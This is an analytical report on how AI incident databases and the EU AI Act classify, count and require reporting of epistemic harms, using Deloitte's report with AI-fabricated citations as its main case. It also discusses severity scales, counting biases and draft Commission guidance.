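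Deloitte's report met that requirement. But a study that found thousands of fabricated references across a research literature would be classed as an issue, not an incident, unless it identified the individual events, even though it would be better evidence of pollution than any one case. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors not to use scale as a substitute for harm. They are thinking of service outages, where thousands of complaints may reflect only inconvenience. The warning is less convincing for a body of evidence, because its value depends on how much of it is sound.

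### What kind of risk it was

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of more than 1,600 risks from 65 published frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains (*Repository Update*, 2025). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes using a language model to classify every incident in AIID into the same domains.

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines the two subdomains that concern misinformation. Subdomain 3.1, "false or misleading information", covers AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information, which can give users inaccurate beliefs and undermine their autonomy. People who act on those beliefs may suffer physical, emotional or material harm.

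The name of subdomain 3.2, "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", seems to cover fakes in a body of evidence, but its definition describes highly personalised misinformation that creates "filter bubbles", where people see only what matches their existing beliefs. Deloitte's document doesn't fit that definition because all its readers got the same text.

The definition of 3.2 is therefore too narrow for the harm its title describes. The language model put the Deloitte report in 3.1, probably the best choice available, but 3.1 describes a user who comes to believe something false. The department's officials and the report's other readers weren't using the AI, and few of them can have formed any belief about Crawford's list of publications. They lost the assurance that somebody had checked the sources. A true report that people no longer believe fits 3.1 even less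 well, because nobody has given its readers false information about its subject. It fits 3.2 only if filter bubbles caused the doubt.

Subdomains 7.3, for AI systems that fail to perform reliably, and 5.1, for people who rely on AI too much, are also plausible. Both describe how the false citations got into the report, arguably better than 3.1 does. (Subdomain 4.1, on large-scale disinformation, requires an intention to manipulate that Deloitte didn't have.) But the classifier has to choose one subdomain for each incident. If the press coverage of a similar case concentrated on careless staff, the classifier might choose 5.1, and anyone searching under misinformation would miss the case.

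The MIT schema also has three fields for causes, which record who or what was mainly responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. The language model classified the Deloitte case as caused mainly by AI, unintentional, and occurring after release. Naming AI as the main cause seems to understate the responsibility of Deloitte's staff, who had reviewed the output.

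The difficulty arises partly because the repository classifies risks, and a risk can lead to several kinds of harm. Its domains also have no separate category for death, financial loss or property damage. Mylius therefore added a scale for harm.

### How bad it was

An early CSET taxonomy had a field for the overall severity of harm (AI Incident Database, *CSETv0*). In their 2023 framework, Hoffmann and Frase left severity and what they called spread for later, and noted that both were particularly hard to measure for intangible harm.

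Mylius's scale filled part of the gap. It began with ten categories based on CSET's. Five cover physical injury, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. The scale replaced CSET's "detrimental content" with "toxic or malicious content", which, at least in name, excludes a citation that a tool invented by accident.

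The MIT AI Incident Tracker's team has since added Psychological Harm, Epistemic Harm, and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse, according to its *Harm Taxonomy*. Of the schemas discussed here, only this one treats epistemic harm as its own type of harm, with the same five severity levels as physical harm or financial loss. It also shows that adding such a category to CSET's structure is not technically difficult.

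The tracker's team says that because the scale rates individual incidents, it "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events". Their example is workers losing their jobs to AI, but invented citations can build up in the same way. Twenty reports with a dozen fake citations each might produce twenty low ratings, but no rating for their combined harm. The lowest level, Negligible, also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader who sees it next to Epistemic Harm can't tell from the rating alone whether the press reports described slight damage or didn't mention any.

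A language model assigns the ratings. The firm Arcola AI runs the software, which processes AIID's source articles on about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*. As Mylius described it, the method in April 2025 used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first pass, the model summarised the incident, identified the reported harms and chose the MIT categories. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only a structured list, because Mylius had found that commentary in the articles led to misclassifications. The model also wrote a short justification for every decision so that people could trace its mistakes.

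Leaving out the commentary probably makes the ratings more consistent. But it may also cause epistemic harm to be missed, because journalists seldom report damage to the evidence as a harm, as they would a refund. In the Deloitte coverage, the clearest statement of that damage was Rudge's complaint about the misstated common law. If the model treats a remark like that as commentary in the first pass, it will have no epistemic harm to rate in the second.

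It is unclear how reliable the ratings are. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that ratings varied more in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those that depend on numbers. Epistemic harm is presumably one of the categories that depend on wording.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents from the reports on them, then settled their disagreements. The team compared eight language models' ratings with the agreed ones. For severity, it measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This measure penalises each disagreement by the square of its size,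 so a difference of three levels counts nine times as much as a difference of one.

The two reviewers' agreement score on severity was 0.31, which by convention counts as only "fair". Several models did at least as well against the agreed ratings, and the team concluded that classification by language model was a viable way to run the tracker. That seems reasonable as a comparison with human reviewers, but if two informed people agree only this well about severity, a model that does as well may still produce rather unreliable ratings.

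The pilot also provides little evidence about epistemic harm. Its reviewers rated ten types of harm, presumably the original ten, and the team's sampling rule gave them one incident from the misinformation domain. It is still unknown whether two people would agree on a rating for Epistemic Harm, and CSET's experience with intangible harm gives reason to doubt that they would. The team plans a larger study.

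### The OECD's form and monitor

To build the OECD's form, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing sources: AIID, the OECD's own monitor, its framework for classifying AI systems, and its portal for product recalls. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 others that supplied missing details. This is a good way to make records compatible, but if none of the sources had a category for damage to knowledge, the method was unlikely to produce one. The recall portal was especially unlikely to have such a category, because recalls usually concern products that could injure their buyers.

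Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. The submitter can leave out the date, the affected stakeholders and any measure of the harm's size.

The options for harm type are physical, psychological, reputational, economic/property, environmental, public interest/critical infrastructure, human or fundamental rights, and "other (specify)". Someone reporting the Deloitte case could choose economic harm for the wasted fee and reputational harm for Crawford and the firm. They would have to put the invented court passage under public interest or "other".

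The OECD's public interest category may be broader than it looks. According to a summary by the nonprofit Globaia, it includes political systems, the rule of law and the social fabric, while damage to trust in institutions counts as reputational harm. On that reading, a false statement of the law could be recorded under public interest and a loss of trust under reputational harm. But the false statement would then have the same label as a power cut, and the loss of trust would have the same label as bad press for a company.

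The form's optional list of critical functions also includes "education and research" and "government operations and public administration". A submitter could therefore report a polluted medical literature as an incident affecting research. That choice would identify the sector, but the submitter would have to explain in the description what had happened to the literature.

The field for quantifying harm has options for economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of affected stakeholders, compensation, and "other (specify)". Deloitte's partial refund could go under compensation. The number of affected stakeholders would be a guess, because nobody knows how many people relied on the report. The dozen or so works that officials couldn't find would have to go under "other". One submitter might count works, another footnotes and a third pages, so nobody could add the entries together.

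A separate field on "breadth of deployment" records how widely people use the AI system, with options from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. This limits its value for recording diffuse harm, because the output can reach far more people than use the system. A single team at Deloitte used the tools on this report, but anyone with an internet connection could read it.

The OECD's monitor already applies similar harm types to news stories. Its entry on the Deloitte case lists economic/property and reputational harm, and names government and business as the affected stakeholders, but not the general public, although the form has that option. The AI-generated explanation beside these tags gives a different reason for calling the case an incident: false information in an official report "harms the integrity of governmental decision-making", which it treats as a breach of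 legal obligations. Neither harm-type tag reflects that reason, so a researcher who used only the tags would conclude that the case was about money and reputation.

The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) describes a similar case, which the monitor added in June 2026. The consultancy KPMG had published a report on AI agents, and GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations were accurate. This time the explanation was that misinformation can be considered harm to "communities and the integrity of information". The OECD's definition has a heading for communities, but neither its list of harms nor the form's harm types include the integrity of information.

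The two consultancies' reports had much the same fault, but the monitor's explanation was based on legal obligations in one case and began with communities in the other. This may be partly because Deloitte's report was for a government and KPMG's was for the public. Still, people filling in the form in different countries would face the same choice, because the form has no entry for information that would settle it.

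### The Deloitte report in every schema

The table below gives the published codes for the Deloitte report in AIID, the MIT risk taxonomy and the OECD's monitor. Entries marked "inferred" are estimates based on the available categories.

| Schema | Coding of the Deloitte report | What remains in the coded fields | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID's harmed-party field | Ten parties, including "Epistemic integrity" and the general public of Australia | The fact of damage to knowledge, and some of the people it affects | The amount of damage, and the difference between a serious and a trivial harm |
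| CSET's taxonomy (inferred) | Financial loss; detrimental content; possibly democratic norms | The wasted money and the presence of false content | The difference between a false public record and a scam |
| MIT's risk taxonomy | 3.1, false or misleading information; caused by AI; unintentional; after deployment | The accidental origin of the falsehoods | The failed human review, and the official status of the document |
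| The tracker's severity scale (inferred) | Ratings for Financial Loss and Epistemic Harm | A rough size for the epistemic harm | The number of false citations, and any connection with similar reports |
| The OECD's monitor | Economic/property and reputational harm; government and business affected | The parties that lost money or standing | The public, and the invented court passage |
| The OECD's form (inferred) | Economic/property, reputational, and public interest or "other"; compensation of A$97,587.11 | The refund, and any count that the submitter chooses to add | A common unit for comparing that count with others |

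The number of invented works is about the easiest thing to measure in the case, but only the OECD's form has an obvious field for it, under "other". None of the six has a field for a baseline, such as the number of false citations in similar reports before consultants used chatbots. A submitter who knew both figures could put them in the OECD form's description, but the form doesn't require either.

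Two of the schemas have a place for corrections. AIID's editors can record a refund or a corrected document as a "response" to an incident, and the OECD's form has an optional field for remediation. But correcting a document doesn't correct others that have already cited it, and neither schema has a dedicated field for those. An ACOSS document, for example, had cited Deloitte's report before Deloitte replaced it.

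AIID's editors have also linked the Australian record to one about Deloitte's health workforce report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which they list as a similar incident. Atherton and McGregor reserve the closer relation of "variant" for distinct events that involve the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms. They also allow a single record to cover a coordinated campaign, in which the same actors use the same tools for a common purpose. The two Deloitte reports were not part of such a campaign, so AIID has a separate record for each but no record of their combined effect on the credibility of footnotes in consultants' reports.

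## How many epistemic harms are on record, and what do the counts mean?

Nobody knows how many epistemic harms AI systems have caused, and it isn't clear how many are on record. Their published share of incidents ranges from 0.4% to about 17%, depending on the category and the sample.

### The totals

In July 2026, 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database had labels from MIT's risk taxonomy. A language model had put 109 of them in the misinformation domain, including 105 (10.6% of the 988) in subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information. If each incident has a single label, the other four (0.4%) were in the domain's only other subdomain, 3.2, pollution of the information ecosystem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database that year, so many had no label.

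A newer and larger study found a higher share of incidents in 3.2. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. They focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because they wanted to know whether those companies had warned investors. Of these incidents, 65 (3.4%) were in 3.2. They describe 3.1 as about as common as a group of three subdomains that together had 169 incidents, which would put 3.1 at roughly 9%.

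The share for 3.2 is more than eight times as high as in AIID, probably partly because the definition is broader. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language models to use 3.2 when "the shared information environment degraded at scale", which covers much more than the filter bubbles in MIT's definition. Their sample is also unusual because it includes only incidents in which someone could name a company that filed with the commission, so it leaves out OpenAI, which didn't file.

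The MIT AI Incident Tracker has no comparable figure for its Epistemic Harm category. The tracker's team publishes its ratings as interactive charts, and the accompanying written findings don't include a total for that category. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analysed an export of the tracker's data that covered 1,498 incidents and ten types of harm, none of them epistemic.

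### Li and colleagues' 499 incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They took generative AI incidents from AIID and AIAAIC and removed duplicates, which left 499. For each incident they recorded what went wrong, what harm resulted and who suffered it, allowing several answers to each question.

According to their slides, 84 of the harms were informational. Of these, 68 were false beliefs or misconceptions, 10 were pollution of the information ecosystem, and 6 were erosion of trust in public information. That is at most 17% of the incidents. (The three figures add up to exactly 84, so either no incident had two of these labels or the 84 is a count of labels.)

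Most of the 84 informational cases concern what people came to believe. Only the 16 cases of pollution and lost trust, about 3% of the sample, have labels that describe damage to something shared. But the informational category also leaves out some epistemic harm. One of the 499 incidents was a Colorado lawyer's court motion that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Fake precedents in a court file are a clear example of a false entry in a public record, but Li and colleagues coded the harms as reputational and as harms to human rights and civil liberties, and listed the lawyer and his client as the people affected. Four cases of lost trust in institutions are also outside the informational category, under political and economic harms.

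The totals for the twelve harm categories add up to 802, about 1.6 per incident, so the sum of the informational harms and another category's total can't be read as a number of incidents.

### News reports and volunteers

Before a harm gets into a database, somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell others. Then the people or software behind the database have to pick up the report and classify it as fitting the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these six stages multiply. If, for illustration, half of all cases got through each stage, only one in 64 would reach the database.

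They expect sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims to get through most often, and slow, diffuse harms least often. An invented citation can easily fail at the first stage, because a reader who doesn't look it up has no reason to suspect it.

Most of the reports come from the news, so journalists' choices affect which harms people can find later. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, had this problem when searching AIID for harms to workers, a subject that also has few fields of its own. A search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, 11 of them about labour, and a search for "scheduling" returned six, all about labour. Ledford eventually found 57 labour incidents, but many of the articles mentioned labour only in the background. Someone searching for damage to evidence would presumably have the same problem with articles that focus on a refund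 or a lawyer's embarrassment.

AIID also depends on a small number of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. If three or four of the most active contributors became interested in fake citations, AIID would probably gain more entries about them even if fake citations had not become more common.

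Companies do little to fill the gap. In Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their filings. No company involved in the 65 incidents in subdomain 3.2 had disclosed that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next periodic filing, but companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms to the public rarely give any individual a claim against the company, so they may never become a financial risk that investors need to hear about. They can't rule out that some companies had such a risk and didn't disclose it.

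### One entry, one case or thousands

One entry can represent almost any amount of harm. In the AI Incident Database, the Deloitte report is one entry, and so is a network of 20 fake YouTube channels that posed as Albertan commentators and drew nearly 40 million views. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) is a single entry for a finding that chatbots give false information in one out of three answers.

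Mengesha and colleagues give an example of how much this can distort a trend, though for a different kind of harm. They searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by someone in the US, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A language model then estimated how many cases each entry represented, giving a total of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and one about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms.

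Matches in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor's software groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a new entry.

### Overlapping categories and classifier error

Allmendinger and colleagues allowed only one type of risk per incident, so they needed rules for incidents that could fit more than one. Under one rule, a fabricated political video belongs in 4.1, large-scale disinformation, if a campaign or a named political group produced or spread it. It belongs in 3.1 if it is a single fake and nobody has identified who was behind it. So if journalists got better at tracing who made such videos, the count for 3.1 would fall, even if the videos and their audiences stayed the same.

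Language models and people also classify some risks differently. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues tested a model on risks that the MIT repository's staff had sorted by hand into seven domains. The model chose the same domain as the staff 83% of the time. In 26 cases it chose misinformation and the staff had chosen something else. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements weren't mistakes. One of the risks was that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The model classified it as misinformation, and the staff classified it as discrimination. Both answers seem reasonable, but they produce different totals for the two domains.

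Allmendinger and colleagues used a detailed rulebook to get two language models to agree on the type of risk, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. This shows that the models applied the rules in the same way, but two models can agree perfectly even when a rule puts epistemic harms in the wrong category.

Classification errors matter most for small categories. If a classifier wrongly put 1% of AIID's other labelled incidents into 3.2, it would add about ten incidents to a category that appears to have four.

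### Estimating the missing cases from two databases

There is a standard way to estimate how many cases are missing from both of two lists. Ecologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count patients. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Database A has 60 cases of official reports with fake citations. Database B has 50. Twenty cases are in both. So A has 20 of B's 50 cases, or 40%. If A is just as likely to contain one of B's cases as any other case, then A has about 40% of all the cases there are. Its 60 cases are 40% of the total, so the total is 60 / 0.4 = 150. More directly:

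total = (cases in A × cases in B) / cases in both = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

Together the databases have 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different cases, so on this estimate they have missed 60.

However, A and B may get their cases from the same source. Suppose that 400 official reports contain fake citations, that newspapers have covered 150 of them, and that both databases rely entirely on newspapers. A picks up 60 of the 150 and B, working separately, picks up 50. B has a third of the newspaper cases, so we would expect it to have 20 of A's 60. The formula again gives 150, which is the number of cases the newspapers covered, not the true total of 400. The estimate would be the same however many cases the newspapers missed.

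If the databases had instead drawn independently from all 400 cases, they would have had only seven or eight in common, because 60 × 50 / 400 = 7.5. Sharing a source increases the overlap and so lowers the estimate.

This is a realistic worry, since Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources. Both are also more likely to include a story that dozens of outlets have covered, so the formula may underestimate even the number of cases in the news. Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If five of the 20 shared cases went unmatched because their descriptions differed too much, the overlap would appear to be 15 and the estimate would be 200. The method also needs one entry per case, which neither database reliably provides.

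The count of epistemic harms is at best a rough estimate of how many cases somebody noticed and reported. To learn about unreported cases, researchers would have to check a sample of the documents directly.

### What a rise in the count can show

A count can go up because people use AI more, because each use is more likely to do harm, or because more of the harm gets recorded. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that consultants write 1,000 reports with AI in one year. Of these, 2% contain fake sources, and one in ten of those ends up in a database, making two entries. The next year they write 3,000 reports, 1% contain fake sources, and one in five of those ends up in the database, making six entries. The count has tripled, while the number of reports with fake sources has gone from 20 to 30 and the chance that any one report contains them has halved.

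Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that relevant conversations in the US rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about a third, while matching entries in AIID rose sixfold. They had only medium confidence in the estimates because they had to assume other companies' chatbots and users resembled OpenAI's.

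Reporting can change for several reasons. AIID's editors have started to track epistemic harms more actively, and Atherton notes that some of the incidents they logged in autumn 2025 had surfaced late. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the typical gap was 117 days, and for a quarter it was more than 485 days. Counts for recent years will therefore be too low until the late entries arrive.

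Using shares instead of counts solves only part of the problem. The share of incidents in 3.1 can fall just because there are more deepfake scams. Reported trends can also disappear in an updated analysis. In one version of the notes to its *AI Incident Tracker*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative named both 3.1 and fraud as clearly rising in share since 2022. In what seems to be a later version, it names only fraud, for 2021 to 2025.

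If the entries are genuine and distinct, a higher count raises the minimum number of cases that must have happened. New entries can also show that a harm has reached a new setting, such as a court or a welfare department. But a higher count can't show that fake citations have become more common per report, or how much less reliable a body of evidence has become.

A flat or falling count isn't very reassuring either. A government report with invented sources was news in 2025. If such government reports become routine, journalists may stop covering them, and the count could fall while the damage grows.

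## Does EU law require epistemic harms to be reported or assessed?

EU law does not list damage to shared knowledge among the incidents that companies must report. A company may still have to report an epistemic harm if it also disrupts an essential service or interferes with people's rights. The duties to assess risks are broader and require the makers of the most capable AI models and the operators of the largest online services to consider effects on society before any victim can be identified.

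Most of these duties are in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. (General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots.)

### Four kinds of serious incident

The current wording of the Act is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

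- (a) someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

This is close to the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but the Act doesn't mention harm to "communities" or a "series of events". Anyone reporting an epistemic harm under the Act therefore has to present it as a failure of infrastructure or a breach of rights, usually one incident at a time.

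### Which AI systems the reporting duty covers

Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report serious incidents to the regulator of the country where they happened. The provider has 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died, or 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because of its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of such purposes, including scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding whether someone can have a loan and identifying people from their faces. Classification depends mainly on the use the provider intends. A consultant's use of a general chatbot to tidy up footnotes isn't on the list of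 high-risk uses, regardless of how much harm the footnotes cause.

If the Australian welfare system that Deloitte reviewed had been an AI system in an EU country, it would probably have been high-risk under the Act, which lists systems that public authorities use to decide who gets or loses benefits. The AI tool that invented sources for Deloitte's report would not have been high-risk. The Act regulates AI that makes decisions about people much more closely than AI that writes the documents officials base those decisions on.

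Two entries on the list come closer to shared knowledge. One covers AI that judges use, or that others use on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. If such a tool invented a precedent, it would at least be a type of system that the reporting rule covers. The rule does not cover an ordinary chatbot that invents the same precedent, even if a lawyer then puts it in a court filing. The other entry covers AI intended to influence an election or how people vote.

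The reporting duty in Article 73 already applies on paper, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed only the part of the Act that classifies high-risk systems and sets requirements for them. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Presumably few providers will report anything under it before December 2027.

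Many older systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but they have until 2 August 2030. A benefits system that a ministry bought in 2026 could therefore corrupt the ministry's records for several years before Article 73 clearly required a report.

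The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. If one company or group of companies makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the provider usually reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of to a national regulator. The same goes for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This could help with harms that build up over many events, since one office is more likely than 27 countries' regulators to notice that many small incidents are alike, although it can only notice incidents that providers had to report.

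### The Commission's draft guidance

On 26 September 2025, the European Commission published a reporting form and draft guidance on Article 73, and it invited comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one, and it still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the Omnibus. The draft has gaps where examples should go, so parts of it may well change. Even a final version would not bind the courts.

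The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts any failure of a system to perform as intended as a malfunction, and its examples include misclassifications and unexpected behaviour. A tool that invents a book while formatting a reference list has clearly malfunctioned, but it is difficult to show that the malfunction led to one of the four listed harms.

An incident causes a harm if "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred" without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers. Counting indirect causes makes it easier to include epistemic harm, which nearly always reaches its victims through somebody who believed a false record. The Commission would exclude incidents that are due to "wrong,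 unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". This probably would not exclude a case where a consultant fails to check AI-written references, because that error is hardly unexpected.

The test works badly when harm builds up. Suppose that five companies' chatbots have put 1,000 invented references into a medical literature, and that doctors can no longer rely on it. Removing any one reference would leave the literature just as unreliable, so by this test no single reference caused the problem. If the harm is instead defined "in its concrete form", so that 1,000 fakes are a slightly different harm from 999, each reference is a cause, but of only a thousandth of the damage, which nobody would call serious.

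A better reply is that the malfunction is the chatbot's general tendency to invent references, and each company's chatbot has contributed about 200 of them. The Act's wording seems to allow this reading, since it refers to a "malfunctioning" as well as an incident. But if any one company's fakes were removed, 800 would remain, and the literature might still be unusable.

**Interference with rights.** The word "serious" appears in the other three kinds of harm but not in (c), the breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Commission nevertheless thinks providers should report only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", because regulators could otherwise receive many reports that require no action. (The Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.) The draft's examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity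 or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

The worry about too many reports is reasonable, but the combination of "significantly" and "on a large scale" makes it hard for diffuse harm to qualify. Such harm is large in scale almost by definition, but usually isn't significant for any one person. One could argue that a polluted body of evidence interferes with the freedom to receive information, which the Charter protects, but each reader's loss would still be small. The phrase "on a large scale" isn't in the Act, so a court could eventually decide that the Commission has set the bar too high.

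The draft comes closest to naming an epistemic harm when it discusses critical infrastructure. A disruption has to be both serious and irreversible, and the Commission lists several signs of irreversibility. One is that important records, such as a civil registry or patients' files, have been lost or corrupted and nobody can reliably repair them. Others include contaminated soil and the loss of a satellite.

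This acknowledges that damage to a record can be as lasting as damage to a power station. But the draft treats the corruption of records as a sign that a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible, so an essential service would first have to stop working properly. A register that keeps running while it gives out false information might not qualify, although it could do more damage than one that has crashed, because people would go on trusting it.

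The Act also has a category called a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and "the functioning of democratic institutions". This category is very close to Smuha's idea of a societal harm, and the Commission notes in its draft that collective interests may conflict with what individuals prefer.

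But in the Commission's view, a provider has to report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. The category therefore shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two, but adds no new reportable harms. If an AI system weakened democratic institutions across the EU without causing any of the four listed harms, its provider would not have to report it under Article 73.

The draft lists criteria for environmental damage, such as the baseline condition and whether the damage is reversible, but it has no equivalent list for information.

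### A corrupted civil registry

Suppose a government uses an AI tool to copy old birth and marriage certificates into its national register, and the tool enters the wrong parents or the wrong date for 20,000 people. The tool probably isn't high-risk, even though this looks like the Commission's own example. The Act's entry on critical infrastructure covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Omnibus has also tied the definition of a safety component to the health and safety of people or property. A tool that copies certificates isn't a safety component, so its provider would have no duty to report under Article 73.

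Suppose instead that the false entries came from a system that decides who is eligible for benefits and updates the register as it goes. That system is high-risk. Whether the disruption is irreversible depends largely on the backups. The registry office can restore the entries if it has a clean copy from the previous week, but it may never be able to if three years of correct entries have been added on top of the false ones and the paper originals are gone. If the provider can't tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible, the Commission wants it to send an initial report anyway. This seems sensible, because the extent of the corruption is often unclear at first.

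Two older EU laws, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and NIS2, which deals with cybersecurity, already require reports from bodies that run essential services, including central government bodies. The European Commission thinks that where those laws require an equivalent report, only breaches of fundamental rights remain reportable under the AI Act. So the passage about corrupted registries may not apply to a registry that belongs to central government.

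The provider would probably still have to report the case as a breach of rights. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and a person whose parents are listed incorrectly in the register may have trouble inheriting a house or getting a passport. With 20,000 people affected, the interference is significant and large in scale.

The registry meets the test because each false entry harms a particular person. A database of court judgments or chemical measurements could be damaged just as badly without containing false information about anyone in particular, but its provider would have a much weaker reason to report the damage.

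NIS2 handles this point better because its definition of an incident doesn't require a victim. An incident is an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of the services that depend on it. EU law can therefore treat damage to a record as an incident in its own right, although only significant incidents are reportable, such as those that severely disrupt a service. The reports also go to cybersecurity authorities, so someone counting AI incidents might never see them.

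### Fabricated citations in a policy report

If Deloitte had written its report for a ministry in an EU country, Article 73 would not have applied. The tool malfunctioned, but tools that shorten summaries and format references aren't high-risk.

Even if the tool were classed as high-risk, the incident would probably not have to be reported. Nobody died, and no infrastructure stopped working. The false references credited a real academic with books she never wrote, which might breach the rule on accurate personal data, but a breach affecting one academic is not large-scale.

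The remaining category is harm to property, which the European Commission calls serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Deloitte repaid a little over a fifth of its fee, so if a report counts as property, the loss is well above 5%. It is less clear that the report became unusable, since the department put a corrected version online and stood by the findings. The Commission was also presumably thinking of physical objects, since it writes about repairing property, replacing it and restoring it to its former state.

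This argument about property also fails to address what was wrong with the report, which is that it misled readers about the law. It would have misled them equally whether the ministry paid €5,000 or €500,000 for it, though the ministry's financial loss would have differed.

Article 50 of the Act is more relevant, although it covers disclosure rather than reporting. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that an AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception would probably have applied to Deloitte's report, because staff had reviewed the references and the firm took responsibility for the report. The exception makes sense if the review works, but Deloitte's reviewers missed many of the errors.

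### A chatbot's false voting information

Suppose a popular chatbot gives users the wrong polling day in the week before a European Parliament election. The Act's entry on elections covers systems intended to influence the result or how people vote. A general chatbot has no such purpose, so Article 73 doesn't apply to it. Article 73 would apply if a chatbot built to persuade people to support a candidate gave out the same wrong date.

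If the system were covered, this harm would be easier to fit into the Act than the harm from the fabricated citations. The Charter protects the right to vote in European Parliament elections, and causing someone to miss the election significantly interferes with that right. But it is unclear whether "on a large scale" refers to the number of people who received the wrong date or the number who didn't vote because of it. The provider's logs might show that 100,000 people received the wrong date, but not how many checked it elsewhere or would have voted if given the right one. If only 300 people missed the election because of the chatbot, the interference was significant for them but trivial for the others who received the wrong date.

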